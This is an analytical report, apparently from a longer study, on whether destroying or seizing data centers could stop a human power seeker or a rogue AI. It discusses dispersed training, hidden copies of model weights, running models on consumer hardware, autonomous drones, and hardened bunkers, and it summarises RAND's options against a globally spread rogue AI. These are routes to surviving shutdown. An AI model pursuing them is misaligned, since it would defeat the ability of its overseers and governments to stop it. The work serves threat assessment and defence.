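Big companies could spread a frontier training run over many sites much sooner, because they own the chips and the cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10 GW run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Opponents would have more sites to attack, but each would draw more than 800 MW on average, so they could all be found in satellite images. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training this widely.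 Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster with making its new Muse models possible.

The small size of training runs over the internet is less reassuring if the power seeker already has a model. With all 20 places filled, the Covenant-72B run had at least 160 B200 chips, nearly as many as the 174 newer chips that can run 10,000 coding agents. A network of that size can't train a frontier model, but it could run many agents.

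### More sites to close, more people to trust

Spreading AI over many sites makes it harder for an attacker to bomb a power seeker's data centers, but it also makes it more likely that an insider will betray the power seeker. Suppose a power seeker has 100 MW of machines and 1,000 guards, and there is a 2 per cent chance at each site that somebody working there exposes the plot.

| Sites | Power at each | Guards at each | Sites to close to remove 90% of the computing | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
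|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 1,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 10 MW | 100 | 9 | 82% |
| 50 | 2 MW | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 MW | 10 | 90 | 13% |

The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much lower if the technicians don't know what the machines are for, which is normal in a rented data center. An informer may know about only one site, but investigators who have found that site can use purchase records, payments and network traffic to look for the others.

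Spreading AI over many sites protects it better against bombing than against police raids. Ukraine took four days to hit three Yandex sites. At that rate, closing 45 sites would take two months, and the power seeker could repair or replace the first ones in the meantime. Police who have the addresses can close that many in a morning. In December 2022, about 3,000 German officers searched some 130 properties and arrested 25 people suspected of planning a coup. Ten guards at each site wouldn't hold off a determined police force, and they would attract attention at an ordinary office building.

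Dispersal takes at least as much electricity in total, and usually more, because small sites use their chips less efficiently and a training run spread across them needs more computing for the same result. But 1 MW at each small site is far easier to obtain than 100 MW in one place, and doesn't require a new high-voltage connection.

Dispersed sites also need working network links, and some depend on a single online service. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's cloud storage. A validator chose which updates to use, and a blockchain coordinated the participants. Cloudflare could at least have interrupted the training run by closing the storage accounts. Every participant could also see the updates, which would make this setup a poor choice for a secret project.

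A head of state gains the most from spreading AI over many sites. Ministries and military bases already have buildings, guards and electricity, and they can house the machines openly under an official purpose. Opponents outside the government would have to win over the staff of many sites or attack them all. Company leaders may control dozens of sites, but each has technicians and often a landlord, and the police can visit them all if the government learns of the plot in time. An outside group needs so few machines that a handful of rooms may be enough. Each extra room adds a landlord or accomplice who might talk, so spreading further soon does the group more harm than good.

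### RAND's options against an AI spread across the world

Vermeer (2025), in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the globe and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examines three responses that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool AI" that would fight the rogue system.

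None of the three is reliable, according to Deep News' summary of the findings, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All have very uncertain effects and could do catastrophic collateral damage.

A nuclear explosion at high altitude creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. In the 1962 American test Starfish Prime, a 1.45-megaton bomb exploded 250 miles above the Pacific and put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. To attack an AI spread over the world this way, a government would have to set off explosions above many countries. The pulses would also hit hospitals, water supplies and power grids, and a nuclear-armed state might retaliate.

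Shutting down the internet would be nearly impossible. Undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the world's internet traffic, but there are too many of them, with too many alternative routes, for anyone to cut them all, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains. A shutdown would devastate the economy, and copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines, though they couldn't coordinate or spread. The rogue AI might also turn tool AI to its own advantage, according to an account of the study by 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

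Vermeer's study is preliminary and covers only these three options, so it is weak evidence that nothing could stop such an AI. It is even weaker evidence about a human group. People trying to take over one country don't need machines on every continent, and their opponents can arrest the leaders, close particular accounts and raid particular buildings without disabling the whole world's electronics. A government can also cut off its own country's internet, as Egypt's did for five days in 2011, although the ruler is usually the one who has that power.

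Tool AI looks more promising against human plotters than against a rogue AI. Opponents could use another developer's systems to search for the plotters' agents. The collateral damage would depend on how aggressively those systems acted, but searching network records would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion.

An attack by people using AI on scattered machines would most resemble one by rogue AI before anyone knew who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. A human group could cause the same confusion, perhaps deliberately, and officials might spend the first days blaming a foreign state or a malfunctioning AI. Once they identified the group, they could start making arrests. Agents that could act independently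 on thousands of stolen machines might keep running afterwards and do serious damage, but they would be of little use to leaders in prison.

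## Stolen and copied model weights on ordinary hardware

Bombing the machines that run a model does not destroy the model if a copy of its weights survives elsewhere. This is an objection to premise 4, because a power seeker with a copy only has to replace the machines.

### What a copy preserves

RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has a model's weights can skip that expense and the research and data collection that went into the model. To run it, they need only its architecture, the way its parts fit together, and compute for inference. RAND notes that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and that a thief might infer it from the weights.

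Model weights are easy to store and copy. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026). Compressed, its weights take up about 1.5 TB and fit on a portable drive. A data center that loses grid power can often run for a day or more on stored diesel, and the owner could copy the weights to another data center in about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. Many developers already run copies in several places, so they wouldn't need to do this.

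But copied weights are useful only with hardware to run them. Suppose a power seeker with 100,000 accelerators has hidden 50 copies of the weights, and a strike destroys all but 200 of the accelerators. The 50 copies are then no more useful than one, because only those 200 can run them. If they are GB300s, they can run about 11,500 coding agents, but not a large robot army that depends on data centers.

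### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a machine has to hold all of it in fast memory:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer bits, and at 4 bits a model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, according to Epoch AI. This shrinks the weights by almost three-quarters, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Rounding much further degrades the answers. Keeping part of the model in slower memory slows its output.

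The working memory holds the model's record of the text so far, plus some supporting software. For a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a record of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 GB of memory. That leaves 23 GB for weights, enough for about 40 billion parameters. At 20,000 tokens, the record takes up about 16 GB and the limit drops to around 25 billion parameters.

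Distillation saves more memory by training a small model to imitate a large one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and a version that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose only from 70 to 74 per cent. A power seeker who wanted a small version of a private model would have to make it before the strike, because distillation needs a great many answers from the large model and then a training run.

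Because the machine has to fetch weights from memory for every token, memory also limits how fast a model can write for one user:

maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token

The table applies both formulas to three open-weight models at 4 bits per parameter, using typical memory speeds for each kind of machine.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Memory needed at 4 bits | Machine | Memory speed | Maximum writing speed |
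|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 TB | Over 1.5 TB | Server with eight GB300-generation chips | 64,000 GB per second | 1,300 tokens per second |
| Google's Gemma 4, 31 billion | 62 GB | 26 GB | Desktop with an RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB per second | 110 tokens per second |
| Google's Gemma 4, 31 billion | 62 GB | 26 GB | High-end laptop | 500 GB per second | 30 tokens per second |
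| Qwen3 8B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 16 GB | 6.5 GB | High-end phone | 70 GB per second | 16 tokens per second |

The speed for Kimi K3 assumes that it uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 did. Real speeds are lower, especially for K3, because its eight chips must also exchange results at every layer. The phone's 16 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but at that speed a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would take more than ten minutes.

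A laptop could therefore give a plotter private advice, but laptops are a poor substitute for a data center. The 10,000 agents in the earlier round-number example write 500,000 tokens per second. At 30 tokens per second each, it would take nearly 17,000 laptops to match that. Each laptop could write somewhat more by handling several requests at once, but it would soon run out of memory.

### How far consumer machines lag behind

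In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and just over 12 months when people voted for the model whose answers they preferred. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, one point less than OpenAI's o1 of December 2024.

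Even the phone model in the table scored 61 per cent on that exam, about twice GPT-4's score in June 2023, with less than half a per cent of GPT-4's estimated parameters. Exam scores probably overstate small models' abilities, though. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI hasn't updated its estimate for consumer hardware, and the lag may have changed since. The newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* forecasts that the most memory in a single consumer machine will stay at 128 GB until at least the end of 2026, enough for roughly 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 would need more than a dozen such machines linked together, so the largest open-weight models no longer fit on a single home computer.

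### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone with a suitable server can run a much better model than would fit on a laptop. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. On its measure, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models varies with the task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, with the longer lag on tests that take many steps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a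 cyber lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

These figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. It notes that part of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* adds that closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models, so a comparison of public models misses them.

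Models several months old can still do serious work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. People could download GLM-5.3 without stealing it, and its developer can't withdraw the copies they already have.

### How well developers protect their weights

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so an outsider would have to steal them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

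In 2024, RAND also defined five security levels that developers and governments still use. A developer at level 2 can probably keep out most opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. A developer at level 5 could plausibly claim to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND said this was not yet possible. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

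The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had itself said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown weaknesses, and that no frontier developer could stop them. This makes the reported rating believable, at least for Anthropic.

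Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the company's existing protections. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly level 4, but says Anthropic can't commit to meeting that standard alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company fears falling behind competitors that don't take the same precautions. In its May 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic set a July 2027 target for major improvements to its defenses against theft of its weights and tampering with its models. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

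Level 5 depends on such isolation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, is meant to let developers reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The defences would have to withstand the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep their most sensitive weights in enclaves with no connection to outside networks, each inside a single building, and would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train a model across distant sites. Following the standard would better protect a developer against theft, but would make it harder to spread its AI across sites so that it could survive bombing.

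### What copies do for each kind of power seeker

A head of state could order a developer to hand over its weights, then store copies at several military bases. If foreign missiles destroyed the main data center, the AI could be running again as soon as officials found enough machines. An American president might find a few hundred accelerators within days, and many more by requisitioning them. A ruler whose country has few chips and can't import more would still have the model, but might not be able to run it at the scale a robot army or a police state needs.

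Company leaders already have the weights, and a hidden copy would survive a police raid on their data centers. But the police would probably arrest the leaders too, so the copy would be useful mainly to a leader who escaped to a friendly country with spare chips.

Security rules could also stop the leaders from making the copy in secret. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive, but it hasn't promised to adopt them alone. Such controls only help against a plot by the leaders if the plotters can't switch them off.

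An outside group can download an open-weight model and run it on rented or second-hand hardware, so destroying the big data centers would barely affect the group. However, everyone else, including the police, can download the same model. Stealing a closed model would put the group several months ahead of people using open-weight models, and further ahead if the developer hadn't yet released the stolen model. The developer would still have a model at least as good, and far more machines.

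### When rivals have the same model

Theft can ruin a plot that depends on exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If the model leaks to opponents with ten times as many accelerators, they can run ten times as many copies. Each backup makes a leak more likely, because it is another place to steal the weights from.

The stolen copy may not reach the plotters' opponents, though. A foreign state that stole the model would probably use it for its own purposes and tell nobody, and it might even want the plotters to win. Opponents who did get a copy would have to check it for secret loyalties and would need a lot of computing power to run it.

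Rivals can also catch up by learning how the model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model can't be locked away like a single file, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A researcher could give some of them away in a brief conversation, so exclusive access is hard to keep for long, even if the weights never leak. But a thief who gets only the weights may not learn how to build the next model.

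### How quickly a copy goes out of date

A power seeker who can't train new models is left with a copy that falls behind newer ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's combined measure. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had an advantage over users of open-weight models for about eight months.

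After that, the thief could switch to Kimi K2.6. A ruler who has lost the sites for training new models could likewise download each new open-weight model, staying some months behind the frontier instead of falling further behind every year. This works only while developers, most of them Chinese, keep publishing models that close to the frontier and the ruler's surviving machines are large enough to run them.

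An ageing copy is a handicap mainly in contests such as hacking, where being even a few months behind could matter. AISI found that some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A power seeker whose best copy dated from March would have missed both.

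## Drones and robots that work without a data link

Copied weights are useless without machines to run them, but drones and robots carry their own computers. In the earlier example, an army of 100,000 robots needed between 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators in data centers. If the robots could do the same work on their own computers, destroying every data center would not stop them. The AI would still have to keep running (premise 1), but it would no longer need large, fixed sites (premise 2).

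### Degrees of onboard autonomy

Onboard autonomy is a drone's or robot's ability to act without a data link, using its own computer. The table divides it into five degrees, from easiest to hardest.

| Degree | What the machine does without a link | Evidence from Ukraine by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding course | Continues on its route, returns or lands | Common on both sides |
| Homing | Follows a target that a person chose | In mass use |
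| Finding targets | Searches an area for targets of a kind set in advance | Some Russian designs, one unconfirmed Ukrainian test |
| Coordinating | Shares work with other machines and adjusts to losses | Small groups, mostly inferred from footage |
| Carrying out an open-ended order | Works out for itself how to "keep this district quiet" | None |

Most drones in Ukraine are linked to a human pilot, not a data center, and each side tries to jam the other's links with radio noise. A power seeker who replaced the pilots with AI in a data center would also need a working link to each drone. The war therefore offers evidence of what drones can do without a pilot or a distant AI steering them.

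### What runs on board

A guidance module can be as simple as a camera and a chip. Software on the chip marks anything in the picture that resembles its training examples and follows the chosen object from frame to frame, while a controller steers towards it.

Navigation without satellites is harder. Motion sensors can estimate a drone's position by adding up its accelerations, but small errors grow with the square of time:

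position error = ½ × sensor error × time²

An accelerometer that is off by 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone 18 metres off course after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. Designers therefore add cameras and altimeters so that the drone can compare the ground below with a stored map.

Power, weight and heat limit the size of the computer a drone can carry. Suppose a small drone needs 300 W to hover and has a 100 watt-hour battery, so it can fly for 20 minutes. A 15 W computer would shorten the flight to 19 minutes. A data center chip like the GB300, which draws about 1,400 W, would shorten it to less than four minutes even if the chip weighed nothing, and the drone would also have to shed the chip's heat.

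Vision models are small enough to run on a small computer. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) says that a Russian drone called the V2U reportedly runs a common open-source vision model. Even the largest versions of that model have fewer than 150 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

But a vision model only labels objects. A machine needs something more like a language model to interpret a new order or question a stranger. Ground robots can carry bigger computers than small drones can. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 W. By the formula used earlier for laptops, it could run a 31-billion-parameter model at about 16 tokens per second, fast enough for a simple conversation but slow for long reasoning.

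### How well homing works, and how common it is

The most widely quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to the report, manually controlled drones succeeded 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation 70 to 80 per cent. Those rates imply an average of five to ten drones per hit under manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation. CSIS gives a drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

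These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that make the technology, and nobody appears to have tested them in a controlled trial. The standard for success was also loose, since the army expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius". Later articles, such as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, don't confirm the figures because they only repeat them. Autonomous homing very likely helps, because both armies keep adopting it in combat, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

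Homing was rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of the nearly 2 million it built. Bondar of CSIS estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*).

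Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that AI homing then spread widely among short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. One Ukrainian company had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026. That is about 1 per cent of the 4.5 million small strike drones Ukraine was producing annually by 2025, but other companies make modules too.

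Russia has made basic homing a standard feature of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one Molniya version in September 2025, compared with 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the Molniya's software tracks it as a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. The drone can then finish the attack if the link fails.

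### Drones that find their own targets

CSIS said in its 2025 report that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us that their forces intercepted in June and July 2025, but no communication equipment in those intercepted in October and November. No operator could have steered the later drones or approved their targets after launch.

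The evidence that V2Us coordinate is weaker. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group. But V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have been in contact with the seven. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference from images.

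Ukraine may have been the first country to use drones that find and kill people without a data link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link in a test in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. The developer has an interest in making the technology sound advanced, and the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the claim.

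Independent assessments from 2026 mostly do not claim that drones are fully autonomous yet. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers and officials from Ukraine and Australia. One interviewee said every producer was working on fully autonomous interceptors, which shoot down other drones, "but they are not there yet". According to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on a battlefield within the next few years. The technology is still spreading. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

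Bondar is more sceptical about other Russian claims. The company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but she found no evidence that it had fielded any. When the Lancet's maker credited it with hitting a fast-moving naval drone, Ukrainian specialists thought the flight path in the video looked like a human pilot's.

Both armies also fly drones that resist jamming without being autonomous. A pilot controls them through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which was typically 15 to 25 km long in January 2026. A power seeker could connect a machine to a distant AI through such a cable, but the machine would still depend on the data center running the AI.

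### Robots on the ground

Ground robots matter more than drones for holding a state, but they are less autonomous. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months of 2026, but it distinguishes unmanned machines from autonomous ones. CSIS describes an all-robot assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which people controlled the machines remotely. Ukraine later tested over 70 types of ground vehicle. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, calls this an early stage in developing fully autonomous ones.

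Civilian robots show more clearly what a local computer can do. In Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics system, introduced in March 2025, a large model in the cloud interpreted the scene and a small program on the robot turned its output into motor commands. The round trip took about a quarter of a second, and without a connection the robot would quickly have run out of movements to make. In June the company introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot. It could fold clothes, unzip bags and learn a new task from only 50 to 100 demonstrations, though the cloud version was still more capable.

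In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid using its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. A factory has mains power, a reliable network and a limited range of objects, so the result is weak evidence about how a robot would perform in a hostile city without a data link, whether the models ran on board or remotely.

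In a test by Artificial Analysis the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, successfully controlling a simulated humanoid robot in 61 of 100 attempts. OpenAI runs that model only in data centers, so a customer's robot that relied on it would stop when the connection failed.

### Strikes, guarding and policing

A drone strike needs only minutes of autonomy. At 60 km/h, a drone covers the last kilometre to its target in one minute and 10 km in ten minutes. If the plotters chose the targets beforehand, destroying their data center after launch would not stop the strike. Onboard autonomy is therefore enough for an opening attack on a government's leaders, like the drone attack in Forethought's scenario.

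But disabling a government's leaders doesn't put anyone in control of the country. Molloy repeats the army adage that a drone cannot hold ground, though she concedes that a ground robot might.

A weapon guarding an area needs less judgement if its owner can accept more mistakes. A minefield keeps people out without any computer, and robots that attacked everyone who came near a parliament would need little more than a motion detector. But they would also kill officials the plotters needed and soldiers who hadn't yet chosen a side. Given Singh's account of why soldiers join coups, killing undecided soldiers would be a serious error.

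Telling friend from foe is harder in a coup than in Ukraine. At the front, robots can identify enemies largely by location, since most people on the far side of the line are enemies. In a coup, both sides wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles. The plotters could give their supporters electronic passes, but a colonel who changed sides would still have a valid pass until the robots received an update.

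Policing requires even more judgement. Suppose cut-off robots check a million faces a day for 100 wanted people, and their software is wrong about 1 per cent of the faces. They will correctly identify about 99 of the wanted people and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly 99 per cent of the people they flag will be innocent. An officer or a larger model could review each match over a data link, but without one the robots have to detain everyone they flag or let everyone go. They also have to cope with crowds, lies, emergencies and a curfew whose hours may have changed since they lost contact.

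A power seeker could instead put servers in each barracks, so that the robots would need only a short local link. By the earlier estimates, a garrison of 500 robots would need 50 to 500 accelerators and between 100 kW and 1 MW of power. Opponents could disable a garrison by shutting down its servers, but they would have to do this at every garrison to disable the whole force.

Human pilots are another substitute for the data center. Ukrainian pilots can now control interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. If AI guidance raises the hit rate fivefold, pilots can hit the same number of targets with a fifth as many launches. A small group of loyal people with little training could therefore carry out many strikes after losing the data center. These people could still refuse orders,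 but the plotters would need far fewer of them than an ordinary army would.

### How long a cut-off force stays useful

A force that loses its data center deteriorates in several ways at once. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What runs down | When it matters | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Minutes for small drones, hours for humanoids | Electricity near the machines |
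| Orders | Hours to days | Radio, cable or a messenger |
| Ability to recognise opponents | Weeks | New images and a few accelerators |
| Number of working machines | Days in heavy fighting, otherwise weeks to months | Spare parts, technicians and new machines |

The need to recharge limits robots most. A humanoid that draws 500 W on average drains a 2 kWh battery in four hours. Keeping 100,000 of them working around the clock would take 50 MW, about as much as a sizeable data center uses. But the chargers could be in thousands of buildings, and a utility would have to black out whole districts to disconnect them.

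Heavy fighting would use up the machines quickly. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, a rate that would exhaust a stock of 100,000 in about two weeks. A police force of robots would last much longer. If 1 per cent broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 74 per cent would still work after a month and 40 per cent after three months.

Opponents would also learn to counter the machines. One of Molloy's interviewees says that drone technology in Ukraine changes every week, and CSIS notes that recognition software needs constant updates as the enemy finds new disguises. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones could do the tasks their makers had trained them for but could not adapt to new conditions without human help. If a cut-off force started with a hit rate of 75 per cent and lost a tenth of its remaining accuracy each week, its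 hit rate would fall to 49 per cent after four weeks and 19 per cent after 13. By then it would be no better than drones without AI guidance.

Retraining a small vision model doesn't take a large data center, though. Bondar describes a Russian system for retraining such models on a unit's own images. Kronshtadt offers it in versions for air bases, field units and headquarters. Kronshtadt often promises more than it delivers, but the idea is plausible because the models are small. An officer could carry the updated software to each barracks on a portable drive. Losing the main data center would do more lasting harm to robots that need a large model to make decisions than to drones that only need to recognise a vehicle.

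A head of state can keep a cut-off robot force running longest, because an army already has depots, technicians, radios and messengers. The leaders of a robot company may know better than anyone in the army how to update the machines, but if they have sold the robots, the customers control the buildings and chargers. An outside group could probably carry out a strike using machines with onboard autonomy, but it would struggle to maintain enough robots to police a city.

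### When the owner can't call the machines back

A robot that works without a link can also keep going after its owners want it to stop. If the plotters made a deal with a general, robots out of contact might still attack the general's troops. The plotters might not learn what had happened, because autonomous drones may leave no video or operator logs, according to Small Wars Journal.

The owner has to decide in advance what the machines will do when they lose contact. If they stop, opponents can halt the whole force by cutting its links, and the objection that the owner can be stopped by attacking data centers regains much of its strength. If they continue, the owner can't recall or redirect them. A compromise is to let orders expire after a fixed time, such as 48 hours. Opponents would then have to hold out for two days, after which the owner would have no working force until contact resumed.

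The same choice affects Forethought's proposal for a remote off-switch on autonomous weapons. A command can't reach a weapon whose link is down, so the weapon would need regular permission to keep working, like the proposed chips with expiring licences. A government could require this in weapons it bought, but plotters who controlled the software might remove it. If the police arrested the plotters but their robots kept fighting, opponents might need to restore the link they had cut so that someone could order the robots to stand down.

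## Buried, defended and self-powered data centers

Robots with good enough onboard computers can do without a data center, but a power seeker who wants to train a new model or watch a whole population still needs a large one. The power seeker might therefore try to make the site too hard to seize or destroy. A hardened site is a data center protected by burial, armour, air defence or its own power supply. If hardening works, premise 3 fails, because opponents may know where the AI is and still be unable to stop it.

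Opponents have five main ways to stop a site: sending cheap drones, dropping heavy bombs, cutting off supplies in a siege, winning over its staff, or arriving with a warrant. The table gives rough judgements of how much each protection helps.

| Protection | Cheap drones | Heavy bombs | Siege | Insiders | Lawful seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, walls and armour | Stops some | Little help | No help | No help | No help |
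| Wide spacing of buildings | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help | No help | No help |
| Air defence and jamming | Stops most | Stops some | No help | No help | No help |
| Deep burial | Protects the halls but not what is on the surface | Depends on depth | No help | No help | Slows entry |
| Own power and stored fuel | No help | No help | Weeks or months | No help | Delays a power cut |
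| Concealment | Until someone finds the site | Until someone finds the site | Until someone finds the site | One informer can end it | Until someone finds the site |
| Remote location | Some help | Little help | Makes a siege easier | Staff are harder to replace | Delays the police |
| Neighbours the attacker wants to spare | Deters some attackers | Deters more | Deters some | No help | No help |

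### Nets, walls and air defence

Russia was already tightening its security rules when Ukrainian drones hit Yandex in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that President Vladimir Putin signed a decree in August letting the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it, including from drones. The rules reportedly affect data centers that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers.

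In late October, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations for data centers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that they divide critical sites into three classes, the highest being sites whose loss would disrupt government work for at least an hour. The ministry recommends that operators make existing sites harder to see from the air and build layers of defence around them. It recommends that strategic sites still under construction go underground or into bunkers, in structures that also keep the cooling and power running. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) adds that the recommendations apply regardless of who owns the site and combine physical reinforcement with electronic warfare equipment.

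Some operators have begun hanging anti-drone nets. The Insider reports that the new measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 per cent and that people in the industry generally called them effective. But according to Antoniuk, the oil company Rosneft admitted in a leaked document that defences such as nets, barriers and smoke screens could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

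Air defence has a similar weakness, because a few successful drones may be enough. Suppose a site's defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others. If 20 drones attack, the chance that none gets through is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. That chance rises to 36 per cent if the defences stop 95 per cent of drones, and to 82 per cent if they stop 99 per cent. Many such drones cost less than $50,000 each, according to the investor Todd Stein in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026), so 20 of them would cost less than $1 million. The first gigawatt of the UAE's new AI campus is to cost $30 billion, which implies about $3 billion for a 100 MW site.

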